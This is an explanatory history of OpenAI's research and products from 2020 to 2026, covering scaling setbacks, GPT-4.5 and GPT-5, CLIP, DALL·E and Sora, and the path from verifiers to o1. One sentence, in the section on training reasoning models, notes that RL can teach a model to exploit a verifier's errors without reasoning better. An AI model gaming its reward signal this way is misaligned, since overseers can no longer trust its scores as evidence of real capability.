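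Arrakis had a sparse design, in which only part of the network works on each input. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* relays reporting that training started in the spring of 2023, that the team soon saw disappointing results, and that managers cancelled the model after a month of attempted fixes. The Information's sources said the problem was that the model ran less efficiently than OpenAI had expected, while The Decoder wrote that its quality was poor. The design had done well in early tests but failed at full size, for reasons nobody has made public. GPT-4's forecasts had worked for a model trained with the same methods as its small predecessors, but this evidently did not guarantee that a new design would scale as predictably.

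Orion was the real successor to GPT-4. In May 2024 Sam Altman told staff that he expected it to be significantly better than GPT-4. By November, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* (2024) had reported that the company was looking for new techniques to make up for slower gains, and Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quoted its details. Employees who had tried Orion found it better than earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It was better with language and perhaps no better at code. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google, where a new version of Gemini fell below internal expectations, and at Anthropic, where a large Claude model was behind schedule.

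In December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-5 had been in development for more than 18 months and that Microsoft had expected it by mid-2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, and both fell short of what the researchers wanted. A six-month run could cost about half a billion dollars.

These reports rely on unnamed employees, but several newsrooms obtained them separately and they agree. The comparison with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is less fair than it looks. OpenAI had historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying in a company talk about the run that this time the aim was about tenfold. Under McGrew's log-linear rule, a tenfold increase in compute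 brings half the improvement of a hundredfold increase, so employees who expected another jump like the last one would have been disappointed even if the rule held perfectly. The smaller increase in compute does not explain why Orion was hardly better at code.

Tootoonchian said the increase was only tenfold because no single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several clusters and change how its system kept track of the training. He thought the next tenfold increase would need a system that better tolerates hardware failures.

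Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year, gave a more basic reason at the NeurIPS conference on 13 December 2024. Dastin (2024) reported for Reuters that he said pre-training "as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power was still growing but the supply of human text was not, because there is only one internet. Hoffmann and colleagues' correction had brought this shortage nearer. Sutskever's view carries some weight because Brown and colleagues had credited him as an early advocate of scaling such models, but he now ran a company that was looking for a different approach, which gave him a reason to say so. Altman, who had products and shares to sell, had posted in November that "There is no wall". Dario Amodei of Anthropic also expected scaling to continue, while his company was reportedly raising billions.

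### GPT-4.5 and the February 2025 roadmap

On 12 February 2025 Altman published a short roadmap, which Willison reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI would next ship GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion, as its "last non-chain-of-thought model". It would then combine the GPT models and its o-series reasoning models in one system, GPT-5, that could set its own thinking time. GPT-5 would include o3, which OpenAI would no longer release separately. Asked about timing, Altman said GPT-4.5 was weeks away and GPT-5 months away.

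GPT-4.5 came out 15 days later. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had intended Orion to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the large, across-the-board improvement people would expect from a model with that name. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, agrees.

OpenAI's launch figures still show gains over GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. GPT-4.5 scored 71.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 53.6% for GPT-4o. On the American school mathematics contest, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and GPT-4o 9.3%. But o1 had scored 74% on that contest five months earlier, with a single attempt per problem and at a lower price. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5 and $150 per million output tokens. Fortune put that at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Lockwood's comparison gives 10 to 15 times because it uses GPT-4o's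 older, higher prices.

Coding may have mattered most inside OpenAI. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". He is an outsider inferring this from the company's behaviour, but his guess fits what employees had said about Orion in November.

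Altman revised the rest of the roadmap less than two months later. On 4 April he announced that OpenAI would release o3 after all, along with a smaller model called o4-mini, and that GPT-5 would follow in a few months. He said that combining everything had been harder than expected, and that the company could now make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought. OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4.1 later that month. GPT-4.1 answers without a chain of thought, so GPT-4.5 was not OpenAI's last model of that kind either. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, the date of Fortune's report on the launch, and it did combine quick answers with longer reasoning.

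Altman's roadmap got the general direction right but not the packaging. Packaging matters much less than the order of the capability steps, and a company may have good reason to change it. Still, half of his specific commitments had failed by spring, even though he was describing mostly finished products. An outline written in 2020 would have had far more time to go wrong.

In the roadmap, Altman announced the end of one kind of product. Two days before GPT-4.5 came out, a Fortune reporter interpreted this as an admission that OpenAI had reversed its core strategy because scaling up pre-training was no longer worthwhile. Altman had not written that, and the reporter had inferred the reason.

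### A limit, or a better use of the next dollar

GPT-5 offers a way to test the inference. According to Transformer, following the old pattern would have required around 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI used less than that, and less even than it had used for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the compute figure for either model. Epoch AI considers the exact numbers uncertain but thinks it very likely that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

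Post-training is everything that happens to a model after pre-training, including the RL that produces a reasoning model. Until about September 2024, labs typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. For a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, tripling the pre-training costs another $400 million, while tripling the post-training costs another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training, so a lab in that position has little reason to buy more pre-training yet.

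Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, which would reduce the hypothetical cost from $202 million to $22 million. It says the estimate is rough, rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. The dollar amounts are also only illustrative; Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's actual training cost somewhat below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4.

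OpenAI could in principle have applied the same RL to GPT-4.5 and had both advantages, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. A larger model is slower and more expensive to run on each RL task. Each change to the method needs experiments, and good training tasks take months to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

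Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run, so it doesn't show that OpenAI spent less on development. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and a separate Epoch AI review found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

No published measurement supports the rival explanation that pre-training had reached a limit, if that means the loss stopped falling as compute rose. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's compute, was on the trend or slightly above it. This evidence is useful but not strong, since it applies a trend from Meta's models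 to OpenAI's. OpenAI also had two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to improve its data and methods, which should have raised the score even without extra compute. GPT-4.5 could therefore have matched the trend even if the return to scale had weakened somewhat.

The case for a limit is stronger if the word means a shortage of good text, or a point where the next improvement costs more than it is worth. Sutskever's argument about data is sound, but he said only that pre-training in its existing form would end. McGrew denied that there was a wall but agreed that returns were diminishing. He told Sequoia Capital that the main use of pre-training in 2025 was to try out better architectures, which would make reasoning cheaper or let a model use more text at once. A new architecture requires pre-training a model from scratch, so on his account labs would keep pre-training new models without making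 each one much larger.

The evidence from 2024 and 2025 fits the second reading better. Scaling pre-training tenfold still gave roughly the expected improvement, but RL had just begun to give a similar improvement at a small fraction of the cost. OpenAI does not seem to have planned the timing of this shift from pre-training to RL. It had been working on reasoning for years, yet it also spent more than 18 months and at least two large training runs trying to turn Orion into GPT-5.

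Epoch AI's reasoning implies that RL's price advantage over pre-training cannot last. It cites an estimate that labs were multiplying RL compute by ten every four months. At that rate, if RL started at a hundredth of the cost of pre-training, it would cost as much after eight months, and tripling either would then cost the same. Epoch AI therefore forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a lack of text or RL tasks limited scaling.

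OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra a year later. Its benchmark scores cannot show whether OpenAI had returned to larger pre-training, because better scores could come from a larger base model, more RL or both. Compute figures for each stage would show this, but OpenAI stopped publishing such figures when it released GPT-4. Such a return is a reasonable forecast for the 2026 models, but nobody outside the labs has been able to confirm it.

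## Image, audio and video, from 2020 to 2026

The best early evidence that OpenAI planned image input is a leak from February 2020, three months before the company published GPT-3. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (MIT Technology Review), reported that the lab's next project was one of its biggest secrets. Her sources described it as "an AI system trained on images, text, and other data using massive computational resources" and as the culmination of the lab's previous four years of research. OpenAI had assigned a small team to the project and expected other teams to fold their work into it later. It kept interns out of the meeting where it told staff about the project. People familiar with the plan said the leadership thought this was the most promising way to reach AGI.

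Hao visited the office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews, according to Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (2020). This is better evidence than one tip, but her description of the project is still a paraphrase of what unnamed people told her.

Hao's report was written before the outcome was known, while Bob McGrew recalled the 2020 roadmap afterwards. Both accounts put images on OpenAI's agenda in 2020, but McGrew remembers more pre-training coming first and more multimodality later, whereas Hao's sources described a single project that combined the two. OpenAI's next large model, GPT-3, handled only text.

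Outsiders could not agree on whether or when OpenAI had unveiled its secret project. Barnett (2020) posted the question *When will OpenAI unveil their secret AI project?* on the forecasting site Metaculus that April, probably because of Hao's report. The 90 forecasters collectively predicted June 2021. Metaculus eventually resolved the question as "Ambiguous".

### CLIP and DALL·E

At the end of 2020, Sutskever predicted in *Ilya Sutskever*, a short essay for the newsletter The Batch, that language models would "start to become aware of the visual world" in 2021. OpenAI announced two such systems on 5 January, so he was mostly describing work that was nearly finished. But he also made a real forecast, hoping that models would understand text better after seeing many images, though he admitted that this had "yet to be proven".

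The first system, CLIP, matches pictures with captions. It consists of two networks, trained together on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. One turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a piece of text, and a score s measures how similar the two lists are. The probability that CLIP gives to caption j for image i is

p(j | i) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

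where the sum runs over all the candidate captions. Training raises the probability of the right one. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, there were 32,768 candidates each time, so a network that guesses at random starts with a loss of ln(32,768), or 10.4. To tell dogs from cats, a user gives the trained system a photo and two captions, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and sees which scores higher. Nobody has to label any pictures for that particular task.

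OpenAI had first tried training the network to write captions, which is closer to how GPT works, but this proved hard to scale. The caption of a holiday photo might mention things the picture doesn't show, so a network couldn't work out the exact words, though it might well pick the caption from a list. In small and medium-sized experiments, training the network to match images with captions was 4 to 10 times more efficient than training it to write them. The vision transformer, a newer type of image network, brought a further threefold gain in efficiency. The best version of CLIP took two weeks to train on 256 GPUs, or about 86,000 GPU-hours.

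OpenAI traced the idea behind CLIP to work at Stanford in 2013 and credited a 2016 paper from Facebook's AI lab as its main inspiration. The 2016 system recognised 11.5% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, without training on the test's own examples. CLIP, also without training on those examples, did as well as a well-known network that had trained on all 1.28 million of them. But CLIP was barely better than chance at counting objects or judging how far away the nearest car was, and it could only choose among texts the user supplied.

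DALL·E, the second system, draws a picture from a description. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) describes it as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million pixels, far too many for a transformer to process one at a time. Bouchard explains that a separate network therefore compresses the picture into 1,024 tokens, in a 32 by 32 grid, which loses some detail. Synced (2021) reported that DALL·E's vocabulary includes both words and these image tokens, and that it receives them as one stream. It can then draw by predicting the next token, as GPT-3 does.

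Neither system fits Hao's description well, because the description mentions "massive computational resources". DALL·E had about a fifteenth of GPT-3's parameters, and OpenAI said CLIP took about as much compute to train as existing image models. They look more like pilot projects. The first OpenAI product that clearly fits is GPT-4, which accepts image input and finished training in 2022. If GPT-4 was the secret project, or grew out of it, the plan took more than two years to produce a trained model. But the description is so vague that almost any large multimodal model would fit it.

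### Attaching an encoder or training on mixed data

A developer can add image input by attaching an encoder, a network that has already learned to turn pictures into lists of numbers, to a finished language model. CLIP's image half is one example. Suppose the encoder cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16. That makes 196 squares, and the encoder produces a list of, say, 1,024 numbers for each. The language model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so the developer needs a connector that converts one kind of list into the other. The simplest connector is a grid of

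1,024 × 4,096 ≈ 4.2 million parameters

which is 0.06% of a language model with 7 billion. The developer can train just the connector, on pictures with matching text, and leave the other two networks unchanged. The language model then treats the 196 converted lists like words in a sentence.

This takes little compute and can't damage the model's handling of text. But the language model receives only what the encoder passes on, so if the encoder has blurred the small print on a receipt, the model can't recover it by reasoning. A model built this way also can't produce images, because it outputs only text.

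A lab can instead include images in pre-training. At DALL·E's 1,024 tokens per picture, a billion pictures would be about a trillion tokens, more than three times the text GPT-3 trained on. The lab has to choose an image format and collect the data before the run starts, and it may have to repeat the run if it chooses badly. But the whole network can adapt to pictures, and it can learn to produce them if it is trained to predict image tokens. It may also understand text better, as Sutskever hoped.

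Developers can combine the two approaches, for instance by attaching an encoder and then training everything further on mixed data. OpenAI describes GPT-4 as a model that learned from a dataset of text and images, which doesn't rule out such a combination.

The choice of method can indicate how far ahead a lab planned. A lab can decide to attach an encoder after seeing how good its language model is, but it has to decide on mixed pre-training before the run starts. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images, so it must have committed to image input by 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Google later made the same kind of early commitment with Gemini.

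Audio also moved from separate models to a single one. When OpenAI added voice to ChatGPT in September 2023, one model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and another model read it out. The language model received only the transcript, so a "fine" spoken through gritted teeth looked the same as a sincere one. GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, handles text, images and sound in a single network, so it can also respond to tone of voice. Here too the announcement came well before the product. Two days after it, Willison warned readers that ChatGPT's "4o" mode did not yet run the new features, and OpenAI did not release the model's image generation until March 2025.

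### The London meeting

GPT-4 could take in images when OpenAI launched it in March 2023, but most customers had to wait to use this feature. Sam Altman explained the delay to about 20 developers at a closed meeting in London that May. Habib (2023), the head of the start-up Humanloop, attended the meeting and reported the following week in *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* that a shortage of GPUs was delaying many of the company's short-term plans.

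OpenAI asked for Habib's notes to be taken down. His page now has an introduction and a notice of the removal, but an archive had already saved a copy, which Fortune (2023) found circulating among programmers. Fortune described Altman's remarks as alleged. OpenAI's request makes it likely that Habib had reported something the company wanted to keep private, though it does not confirm every item. The notes are still unusually good evidence of a plan, because Habib attended the event and wrote them within days, before anyone knew how the plan would turn out.

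Altman called the roadmap for OpenAI's API provisional. Developers use the API to build the company's models into their own software. Two of the roadmap's items involved the context window, which is the amount of text a model can handle at once, and fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a customer's own examples.

| Item in Habib's notes | Planned for | What OpenAI shipped |
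|---|---|---|
| Cheaper and faster GPT-4 (the top priority) | 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, in preview from November 2023 |
| Longer context windows, plausibly up to 1 million tokens | 2023 | 128,000 tokens in November 2023; 1 million with GPT-4.1 in April 2025 |
| Fine-tuning for the latest models | 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023; GPT-4o in August 2024 |
| An API that remembers the conversation | 2023 | Assistants API, in beta from November 2023 |
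| Multimodality | 2024 | Image input in ChatGPT from September 2023; in the API, a preview in November 2023 and general release in April 2024 |

The roadmap was largely accurate. All four items for 2023 arrived that year in some form, although the fine-tuning was for a model older than GPT-4 and the context window was at the low end of Altman's suggested range. Multimodality came early in ChatGPT, but the roadmap covered the API, where the general release came in 2024 as planned. However, Altman was looking only about a year and a half ahead, and his roadmap, like the GPT-4 announcement, concerned the release of image input that OpenAI had already developed.

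The GPU shortage is a plausible reason for the delay. A picture in DALL·E's format takes up 1,024 tokens. If GPT-4 used a similar number, attaching a photo to a 100-token question would make the model process about 11 times as many tokens. OpenAI was already unable to offer its longest context window, 32,000 tokens, to more customers. The Decoder suggested at the time that the delay might give Google DeepMind a head start with Gemini. Either that risk or additional GPUs could explain why OpenAI released image input in ChatGPT ahead of schedule.

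Altman also told the developers, some of whom feared competition from their supplier, that OpenAI would release no more products beyond ChatGPT. But in December 2024 the company released Sora, a video generator with its own website, and in 2025 it added a Sora app.

### Why OpenAI gave up video generation

By April 2026 OpenAI had shut Sora down. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI made the decision because it did not have enough computing power even for its two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems for people.

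He also gave a technical reason, calling Sora "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models. Sora is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a video remains. Improvements to GPT do little for such a system, so OpenAI would have had to pay for two lines of research. It kept image generation, which is also popular, and speech, because both now run on the GPT architecture. Sora research continues, but for robotics.

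Brockman's explanation fits what OpenAI kept and what it dropped, though he was defending a decision that had disappointed some customers, and an argument about the "tech tree" sounds better than saying the product was too expensive. His explanation also fits the London notes, in which the same shortage of chips held back a finished ability. Both times the shortage helped determine what customers got, and in 2026 they lost a product they already had.

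Brockman went further and claimed that the debate over how far text models can go was over: "It is going to go to AGI." His main evidence was that OpenAI's model had taken 12 hours to solve a problem a physicist had been working on for some time. That is impressive, but physics problems come in text and equations, where a language model should be strongest.

### Whether AI needs video

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known holder of the opposite view. He thinks that human-level AI needs a world model, a system that learns to predict what will happen in its surroundings, and that text can't supply one. In 2024 he supported this with a calculation. A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps 20 million bytes a second:

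16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

On these figures the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data, nearly all of it by looking.

The calculation's weak point is that it counts repetitive visual data in full. One second of looking at a kitchen is much like the next, while a page of text rarely repeats itself. People born blind also learn to reason well without most of those bytes. The calculation gives good reason to think that video contains a lot that text leaves out, particularly about how objects move, but it doesn't show that an AI needs video for mathematics or office work.

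At the end of 2020, Sutskever wrote that text was incomplete because people live in a visual world. In March 2023, the day after GPT-4's launch, he told Nvidia's chief executive that a network which accurately predicts the next word is already learning a world model, according to the transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). The two statements are compatible, since a world model can have gaps. The Cognitive Revolution's *Teaching AI to See* lists similar arguments for and against going beyond text. Some researchers appeal to grounded cognition, the theory that human concepts rest on perception and bodily experience, though today's multimodal models don't work the way that theory describes. The opposing argument is that language models already reason and form abstractions, with no obvious limit so far.

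*Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models* (Bai, 2024) describes a model trained on 420 billion visual tokens and no text. It predicted the next token, as GPT does, and the method kept working well as the model and data grew. So visual data can teach a network a good deal without language. The experiment didn't test whether a language model would reason better with such training, as Sutskever had hoped in 2020 and as LeCun's argument requires.

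It does weaken Brockman's view that there are two separate branches, because a lab could in principle also train a GPT-style model on video. Brockman had rejected a second kind of model, and his "text models" already take in pictures and speech. LeCun's complaint would still apply if those models learned too little from video. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by focusing on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes".

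## Test-time compute, from the first experiments to o1 and R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but its researcher Giambattista Parascandolo had been asking GPT-3 to think before answering since 2021, when he joined the company to work on reasoning. At an OpenAI forum event on 3 October 2024, he showed slides copied from his old presentations, including one of the first he gave to colleagues.

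One slide showed a word problem about a shop that sells 29 bags of potatoes and then another 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilograms. GPT-3 gave the total weight as 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo changed only the prompt, telling the model to think first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the first batch and 119 for the second, and gave the correct total of 322.

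The trick was unreliable. When he asked how many musical instruments there are among a clarinet, a piano and a dog, GPT-3 often answered one. When he told it to think first, it excluded the dog, but then wrote that a piano is not an instrument either and answered one again. It answered two when he asked it to break the problem down step by step, though not every time.

Writing out the steps helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, about two operations per parameter. If GPT-3 has to answer immediately, it has about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations to find the answer. Writing fifty tokens of intermediate steps gives it fifty times as many. The model can also use the results it has already written, so after writing 203 and 119 it only has to add them.

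The slides predate o1's success, but Parascandolo chose them afterwards and may have left out ideas that failed. OpenAI's maths researchers thanked him for feedback in a paper published in October 2021, which supports his dates. He was not the first to notice the effect. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* links to users of the 4chan message board who had GPT-3 work through arithmetic step by step in 2020. Parascandolo presented his aim as a general reasoner that would learn to do its own reasoning, without separate training in every subject. This was a new researcher's ambition, presented at a research meeting, and not a company plan.

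### Voting and verifying

Prompting could improve a model's reasoning only to a limited extent. Parascandolo explained that the chains of thought were short and fragile, and that training text contains few good examples because people rarely write down their inner monologue. Researchers could get better results from the same model by letting it make many attempts.

The simplest way to use many attempts is to take a vote and choose the most common answer. If a model is right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 15% of the time, the right answer will almost always have the most votes after a hundred attempts. But if the model is right 30% of the time and makes one particular mistake 50% of the time, voting reduces its success rate to almost zero.

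*RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides (Brown, 2026), gives the example of Minerva, a Google model from 2022. Voting raised its score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, from 33.6% to 50.3%. The gain levels off before 100 attempts, because by then the leading answer to each problem is usually clear and more votes don't change it.

Voting also can't rescue a right answer that seldom appears. Another of Parascandolo's slides asked GPT-3 to count the objects in a long list, and it gave the right answer a probability of only 2%. For a model that is right on 2% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right is

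1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

So the right answer is probably somewhere in the pile, if something can pick it out.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a second model, called a verifier, to choose among a language model's solutions. They collected 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on 7,500 of them, had it write 100 solutions to each, and marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. The verifier learned to predict those marks. On a new problem, the fine-tuned model writes 100 solutions and the verifier picks the one it rates highest.

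With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues therefore estimated that the method was equivalent to about a 30-fold increase in model size. But the smaller model reduces compute only in training. To answer a question, it generates 100 solutions, and a verifier of the same size evaluates them. Per token of solution, this takes compute proportional to 2 × 100 × 6 billion, or 1,200 billion, parameters, about seven times as much as the large model needs.

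The small model's score rose as it generated more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then began to fall, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. In the same paper, the small model's score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2% when the researchers trained it to give only the final answer without any steps, which is the effect Parascandolo's slides illustrate.

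The paper shows what OpenAI's maths researchers wanted in 2021. They extrapolated from GPT-3 models of different sizes and estimated that fine-tuning alone would need about 10¹⁶ parameters, 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had, to solve 80% of the problems. A bright middle-school student can solve these problems. They wrote that this estimate "strongly motivates the search for methods with more favorable scaling laws", and they titled one of their experiments "Test Time Compute". So at least one team at OpenAI had concluded, before GPT-4 finished training, that larger models alone were an impractical route to reasoning.

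Outcome supervision marks only the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared it with process supervision, in which people mark every step. They collected 800,000 such marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Their verifier, built from GPT-4's base model, estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies the estimates together. A ten-step solution with 98% for every step scores 0.82. If one step drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.08.

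The researchers tested the verifiers on 500 MATH problems held out of training, with up to 1,860 candidate solutions per problem. The process-trained verifier chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-trained verifier and 69.6% for a plain vote. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of such techniques, puts the advantage of process over outcome supervision at about 8%, which matches the relative difference between the first two scores. The three methods ranked in the same order, with scores of 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, on more than 200 questions from recent American exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry. On the calculus exam, however, the outcome-trained verifier did worse than the vote.

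This comparison was not perfectly fair, because the two verifiers had been trained on different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues repeated it with smaller models and identical solutions, using their large verifier in place of the human markers, and process supervision again did better. They deliberately did not apply RL to the model that writes the solutions, though they called this "a natural next step". Their paper came out in May 2023, sixteen months before OpenAI released a model trained by RL to reason.

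### Training the model to reason

Voting and verification don't change the model, and each attempt starts from scratch, so later attempts can't benefit from mistakes in earlier ones. RL trains the model to write better reasoning, which can include noticing a mistake and going back.

OpenAI has not published the algorithm behind o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish the one it used for its reasoning model R1, and the core of it is simple. For each question, the model writes 16 solutions and a program checks the final answers. A right answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training procedure then calculates an advantage for each solution,

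A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four of the 16 solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the right solutions slightly more likely and that of the wrong ones slightly less likely. If three of the four right solutions contain a line such as "that can't be right, let me check", and only two of the 12 wrong ones do, that line becomes more likely, even though nobody told the model to check its work. If all 16 solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. OpenAI's web agents had the same problem in 2016.

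A lab could also reward each step with a process-trained verifier. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that this is risky as the main source of reward because the verifier is itself a trained model that makes errors, and RL can train the other model to exploit those errors without reasoning any better. The drop that Cobbe and colleagues saw after 400 solutions was a mild case of this, since their model wasn't being trained on the verifier's scores.

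### GPT-Zero, Q✱ and Strawberry

The public first heard about this research in November 2023, during the week when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. On 22 November, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. It also reported that a project called Q✱ (pronounced "Q-star") could solve grade-school maths problems.

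According to the video *Q*, subtitled "Clues to the Puzzle?", The Information's own sources said that Ilya Sutskever had led a technical breakthrough, which two other senior researchers had used to build Q✱. The sources traced the work to a secret project called GPT-Zero, whose team thought language models might do much more if they had more time and computing power for each answer. Lukasz Kaiser reportedly had a key role in it, which at least fits his co-authorship of the 2021 verifier paper.

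OpenAI's Strawberry project became public in July 2024. Reuters, which had seen an internal OpenAI document about it, reported that the project was meant to improve the models' reasoning and had previously been called Q✱.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, recorded soon after o1's release, the researchers confirmed that Strawberry was their project. Lightman's best guess was that somebody had been eating a box of strawberries when the team needed a code name. Brown gave a longer account in Latent Space's June 2025 podcast *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*.

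| Claim | First reported by | What OpenAI staff said later |
|---|---|---|
| An early project on test-time compute | The Information, November 2023 | Brown said Sutskever and others had already been working on reasoning and RL by late 2021 |
| Its name was GPT-Zero | The Information, November 2023 | Nothing; Latent Space still called it a rumour in 2025 |
| Q✱ existed | Reuters and The Information, November 2023 | Altman declined to comment on an "unfortunate leak" |
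| Researchers' letter about it contributed to Altman's dismissal | Reuters, November 2023 | OpenAI denied it |
| Strawberry was a reasoning project | Reuters, July 2024 | The team confirmed that it became o1 |
| Strawberry was a new name for Q✱ | Reuters, July 2024 | Not confirmed |

Nobody at OpenAI has said what Q✱ consisted of either, and outsiders' guesses about it, like their later guesses about o1, were often wrong.

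Unlike the earlier reports, the July 2024 report includes the project's purpose. According to Reuters, OpenAI wanted the models to plan ahead, browse the web by themselves and carry out "deep research" with the help of a computer-using agent. Within seven months, OpenAI launched its Computer-Using Agent and Deep Research. The report is contemporaneous evidence that, by mid-2024, OpenAI intended reasoning to lead to agents, but it doesn't show when the company formed that intention.

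### Brown's account

Before he joined OpenAI in 2023, Brown had built programs that played poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy. He found that giving these programs time to compute before they acted improved their play as much as making their models at least a thousand times larger, but language models in 2021 answered without this extra computation.

Brown told Latent Space about a meal with Sutskever late that year. Brown thought AGI was still far off, because language models needed a general way of reasoning and he expected researchers to take a long time to find one. Sutskever agreed that they needed it but said that maybe it wasn't that hard. Brown now says his forecast was wrong. This account of the conversation relies on Brown's memory, but he says that after joining OpenAI he read internal documents on Sutskever's thinking in 2021, 2022 and even earlier, and that they showed a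 clear vision of what was needed. If OpenAI released those documents, outsiders could see how much of the later sequence Sutskever had foreseen.

By Brown's account, the results became conclusive in October or November 2023, about when the Q✱ story broke. His colleagues then argued over how much the results mattered. Most of OpenAI's resources were going into scaling pre-training, and compute for reasoning had to come from other projects. One person left for a rival lab thinking OpenAI was overrating its reasoning models, then saw the rival change its whole research agenda when o1 came out.

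Researchers also disagreed about what the work was for. Brown recalls that many valued reasoning and RL as a way to learn more from limited data, not as a way to scale test-time compute. In 2023, The Information's sources had likewise described the breakthrough as a way around the shortage of good training data. The 2021 verifier paper shows that some people at OpenAI were already interested in test-time compute for its own sake, but this was evidently not the common view.

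Two other members of the o1 team also remember doubts about whether the reasoning approach would work at all. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that he had less conviction than Brown at the start. Akkaya, who joined OpenAI around early 2019 to work on robotics, had expected robots to be the way to AGI, and she said the reasoning approach was not obvious to her "for the longest time". Their interview neither confirms nor contradicts Brown's account of the argument over resources, which came later, once the approach had started to work.

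Lightman had spent most of two and a half years trying to make models better at maths, and his team had built several specialised systems for it. In his account, the turning point came when a model trained by the new method beat all of those systems on maths tests. When he read its chains of thought, he saw it get stuck, write that something was wrong, and go back to look for another approach. He had not expected this backtracking from a model that only predicts the next token.

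Brown said the team had discussed at length how to make a model backtrack and correct itself. They eventually decided to let it think for longer, "at least as a baseline", meaning a simple method to compare cleverer ones against. The model then learned to do both without a method designed specifically for either.

OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen its goal by about 2021. Several people remember it that way, and the verifier paper supports them. Brown says the leadership kept investing after early setbacks, even though much of the research failed. But the method that worked surprised some of the people who built it, and it beat the specialised systems on which the maths team had spent much of its time.

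### The launch of o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. The company reported that o1 reached the 89th percentile in programming contests on the site Codeforces and did better than people with PhDs on graduate-level science questions. Its score in the American school mathematics contest would have put it among the top 500 students in the country.

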